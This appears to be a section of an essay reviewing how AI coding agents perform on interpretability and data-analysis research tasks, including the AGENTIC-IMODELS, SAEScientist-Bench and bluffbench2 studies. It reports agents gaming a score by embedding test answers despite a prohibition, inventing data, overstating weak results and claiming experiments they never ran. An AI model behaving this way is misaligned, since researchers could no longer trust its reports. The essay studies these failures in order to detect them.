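Chanin agreed that some of Claude's improvements were probably noise and that Claude had tuned its methods too closely to one synthetic model. Chanin still considered such searches worthwhile, even if 90% of the results were noise, because they are cheap to run and occasionally produce a real insight. Another commenter's Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task with a different method, which switched off active latents that did not help the reconstruction. That method had not been tested on SAEBench either.

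In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) checked an agent's improvements on cases the agent had not used during its search. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Each rule depended on one to four of ten listed properties, such as colour or horsepower. A second language model saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict further ones.

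Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve this predictor. It tried 78 variants, while the researchers only managed the process and offered general encouragement. The best earlier method was RelP, which traces how much each part of the input affects the answer.

| Test cases | Accuracy with RelP | Accuracy after the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car purchases, used in the search | 80.7% | 82.7% |
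| Other kinds of decision | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Models trained to give false explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The gains carried over to new cases, so they were probably not all noise, but most were smaller than their error margins. Claude Code discarded more than 45 attempts, including some that used SAE latents, attention weights and hidden states, and found no new kind of signal. The experiment does not show whether the agent missed a better signal or none exists.

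To learn more about the failures, the researchers also tested whether each tool's scores distinguished the properties in a model's hidden rule from other properties. SAE-based scores did no better than chance, while RelP's distinguished them well. Some other tools' scores depended mostly on which property was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it. Low accuracy was enough to reject these tools, but not to determine what they were measuring.

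### When the agent's target is interpretability

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents directly optimized an interpretability score for statistical models of tabular data, not neural networks. Each agent wrote programs that fit a model to data and print a description of the model. A language model then answered questions using only that description, and the score was the share it answered correctly. For instance, if the description is *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01 and the question is what the model predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the others are 0, the correct answer is 5.97. Automated interpretation of latents also scores a description by how well a language model can make predictions from it.

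The agents produced 467 models in nine runs. Many combined accurate predictions with high interpretability scores. Others scored well because their descriptions contained the answers to the test questions, although the prompt prohibited this.

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 questions and kept 157 of them for a separate test. The models that recited answers did much worse on those 157, and the researchers found the reason by reading the descriptions. A metric exposed the cheating only because people had anticipated it and withheld part of the test. For the remaining models, scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.65.

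A description can also differ from the model it describes. In eight of ten high-performing models that Singh and colleagues examined, the agents had designed the description separately from the predictor. Some descriptions gave a single slope for a relationship that the model treats as a bent line. A single slope is easier to use, and the questions allow some error, but a reader would not learn about the bend. The score still measured something useful, since data-analysis agents given the evolved models improved their ratings by between 8% and 73% on a benchmark with expert reference analyses.

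### Searching for one latent among 131,072

An agent can also use an existing SAE to study a model. In SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues asked agents to find the latent in a Gemma 2 9B SAE that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms. The agents wrote their own test texts, saw which latents fired on them and submitted one latent. Ten agents did each of 20 tasks three times. The benchmark compared their choices with reference latents that experts had selected.

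| Score | What it measures | Best agent | Expert reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | How prominent the latent is among all latents on relevant text | 75.35 | 100 |
| Selectivity | How reliably it fires more on relevant text than on other text | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | How much strengthening it brings the concept into the model's answers | 31.47 | 57.75 |

A different agent was best on each score. The selectivity figures mean that a relevant text activated the latent more than a control text did in about 96% of comparisons for the best agent and 99% for the experts. The experts had somewhat of an advantage, because the people who chose most of the reference latents had checked them on the same texts later used to score the agents.

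Some of the agents' worst errors came from misreading their own measurements. In one Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same passage in three languages. The latent it chose fired more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Claude submitted the latent anyway, and strengthening it produced no Portuguese.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. It tested its latent on the history of a patient who had no symptoms, and the latent fired at 70.25, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report. The latent probably responded to the format of medical records. When Tan and colleagues strengthened the latent and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma replied as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

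In both cases the agent designed a good test and got a result that contradicted its conclusion, but did not treat that result as an anomaly. A better metric or more data would therefore not have helped.

Opus 5 did much better on the concept "cat". One candidate latent looked convincing because it fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a pet cat. Without being told to check for matches on spelling, Opus 5 then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and the latent fired at 44.00 and 24.54. The latent was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it and chose the reference latent.

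GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a weakness in the reference latent for Portuguese, which was the expert choice. The latent fired at 20.96 and 26.81 on two Portuguese passages, but at 33.67 on an English passage about the Portuguese language. Sol submitted another latent that did not fire on the English passage. The benchmark's own texts had not exposed the problem because the reference latent separated Portuguese from everything else in them perfectly.

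Sol's latent steered the model slightly better than the reference latent, but it fired more weakly, and its rank score was only 3.97. Its overall score was 64.2, against 95.0 for the reference. There are reasons to prefer a latent that fires strongly, but the benchmark score included no credit for what Sol had found. An agent trained to maximize this score would learn to submit the reference latent despite the flaw.

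Tan and colleagues conclude that careful hypothesis testing determines success, but their results support this only partly, because testing more candidates helps only if the agent reads the results correctly. Opus 5 tested the reference latent and rejected it in 27 of 60 investigations. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only nine, and in another 21 it saw the reference latent in its results but never tested it. The two models' overall scores were nearly identical, at 65.4 and 65.0.

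### Patterns that nobody asked about

All these tasks told the agents what to look for. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) studied how such instructions affect people. They made up data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people, which form a picture of a waving gorilla when plotted against each other. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses about averages and correlations, and to report anything else they noticed in the data. They gave a second group only an open question.

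Nine of 14 students with the open question (64%) found the gorilla, compared with five of 19 who had hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher describe the first group as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. With only 33 students, this is modest evidence. A plausible reason for the difference is that students could test the hypotheses without plotting the data, and many never made a plot.

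Critics have objected that the experiment simply misdirected the students' attention, as Yanai and Lercher report in *The data-hypothesis conversation*. Misdirected attention is the concern with research agents, because an agent that can raise its score without making a plot is in the same position as the students with hypotheses.

Early language models missed the gorilla in the data even when asked an open question. In *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both plotted the data and then discussed averages and correlations. When the experimenter uploaded an image of the plot, ChatGPT described an artistic pattern and Claude described artificial lines and curves, but neither recognized a gorilla. *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset* describes a similar trial in which OpenAI's data-analysis tool drew the chart without comment and reported a highly significant difference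 between men and women. Both trials were informal and used models that are now old. In the first, both models noticed that something was wrong once they were given the image, so part of the problem was that they had not examined their own plots.

Models can also describe the trend they expect instead of the one a plot shows. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, written for the software company Posit, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly reversed relationships in well-known datasets. In one, cars with more horsepower appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plotted the altered data and then described the plots as showing the usual trend.

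Couch and Altman tried letting a model write private notes, giving it more time to think, and having a second model describe the plot first. None of this helped much on the altered datasets, but newer models did better. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026), they report that the best score on those datasets rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for one released in June 2026. Some models may have seen the test in their training data, but Posit found that newer models also handled the same kind of alteration in longer, more realistic sessions.

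Posit (2026) then built a harder test, bluffbench2, in which the data for an ordinary analysis session contain a subtle flaw. For example, a sensor may have got stuck on one value, or someone may have filled in missing values so that they lie exactly on a line. The agent first makes a few unrelated plots and tables, then a plot that shows the flaw. It gets a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it when the user asks what the plot shows.

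The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit thinks they could not see the flaws well enough, because models consistently reported slightly more obvious versions. If they had seen the flaws but not reported them, a follow-up question about the plot should have raised the scores more. Posit expects an attentive analyst to do well on the test, but this is a judgement, not a measured score. Such results can become outdated quickly, as the 73% score on the earlier test shows.

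Models sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the flaw. A fitted line shows what the analyst assumes about the data and can distract from what the data look like. The linear probe for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count could have misled an agent in a similar way.

The calendar circle is much more obvious than the flaws in bluffbench2, so a current model that made the right plot of the weekday cluster would probably recognize it. But the model would first have to decide to make that plot, and Posit's tests do not measure this because the user asks for the plot.

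No published test seems to plant an unfamiliar anomaly in an interpretability experiment and score whether an agent reports it. Bluffbench2 comes closest, but it uses ordinary data analysis and problems that analysts already know. The ghost grads bug, which lowered the loss, would make a good test case.

### Reasons to expect agents to notice more

Some evidence comes from agents with no score to maximize. The interpretability company Goodfire gave an agent the DNA model Evo 2, an SAE for it and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features related to known biological concepts (*You and Your Research Agent*, 2025). One latent the agent found fires on genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found and published the same latent.

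The agent chose its own analysis and picked out something that experts had also considered important. But the task in its prompt was to look for matches with known biology, which excluded latents without such a match. Most of the anomalies in this field did not match what researchers already knew.

Agents also know more subjects than any one person. In Goodfire's example, Evo 2 behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent would recognize these as the codes that tell a cell to stop building a protein, but a machine-learning specialist might see only arbitrary triplets. Similarly, Claude used a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. Such knowledge matters for noticing things, because people had to know the calendar to recognize the weekday circle.

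The amount of material inspected also matters. Engels and colleagues inspected only about half of their GPT-2 clusters by eye, while an agent could inspect all of them. In SAEScientist-Bench, the agents submitted more than 49,000 texts across 600 investigations.

Many agents can also study the same question at once. If one agent has a 16% chance of noticing a flaw and ten agents work independently, the chance that at least one notices is

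$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.83$$

This is the best case, because copies of the same model have the same visual limitations and biases, so if one misses a flaw, the others probably will too. Using agents built on different models, or given different instructions, should help more.

More agents also produce more false reports. Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism. They sometimes invented data when a bug blocked them, described an F1 score of 0.5 as meaningful, or accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error. Claude made the opposite mistake when a bug led it to conclude that an idea had failed. In both cases the agent accepted the first explanation of a result without checking the code. Someone who received a hundred anomaly reports from such agents would have to work out which were real, and Goodfire already considers human checking the main bottleneck.

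*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) describes the same bottleneck. Some agents claimed to have removed parts of a model to test their effect, but their code contained no such experiment, so there were no results that could reveal an anomaly. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list the agent had been given.

Other agents can do part of the checking. At Goodfire, GPT-5 read the record of Claude Sonnet 4's work on an experiment and found an error. Chenhao Tan and colleagues are building an agent that tests whether the code follows the plan, whether the results can be reproduced and whether they hold in new cases. The first two checks would catch an ablation that was never run, but not absorption, because an SAE that absorbs features does so every time the experiment is repeated correctly. The third might catch absorption if the new cases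 included words such as "short", but a person or an agent would have to think of including them.
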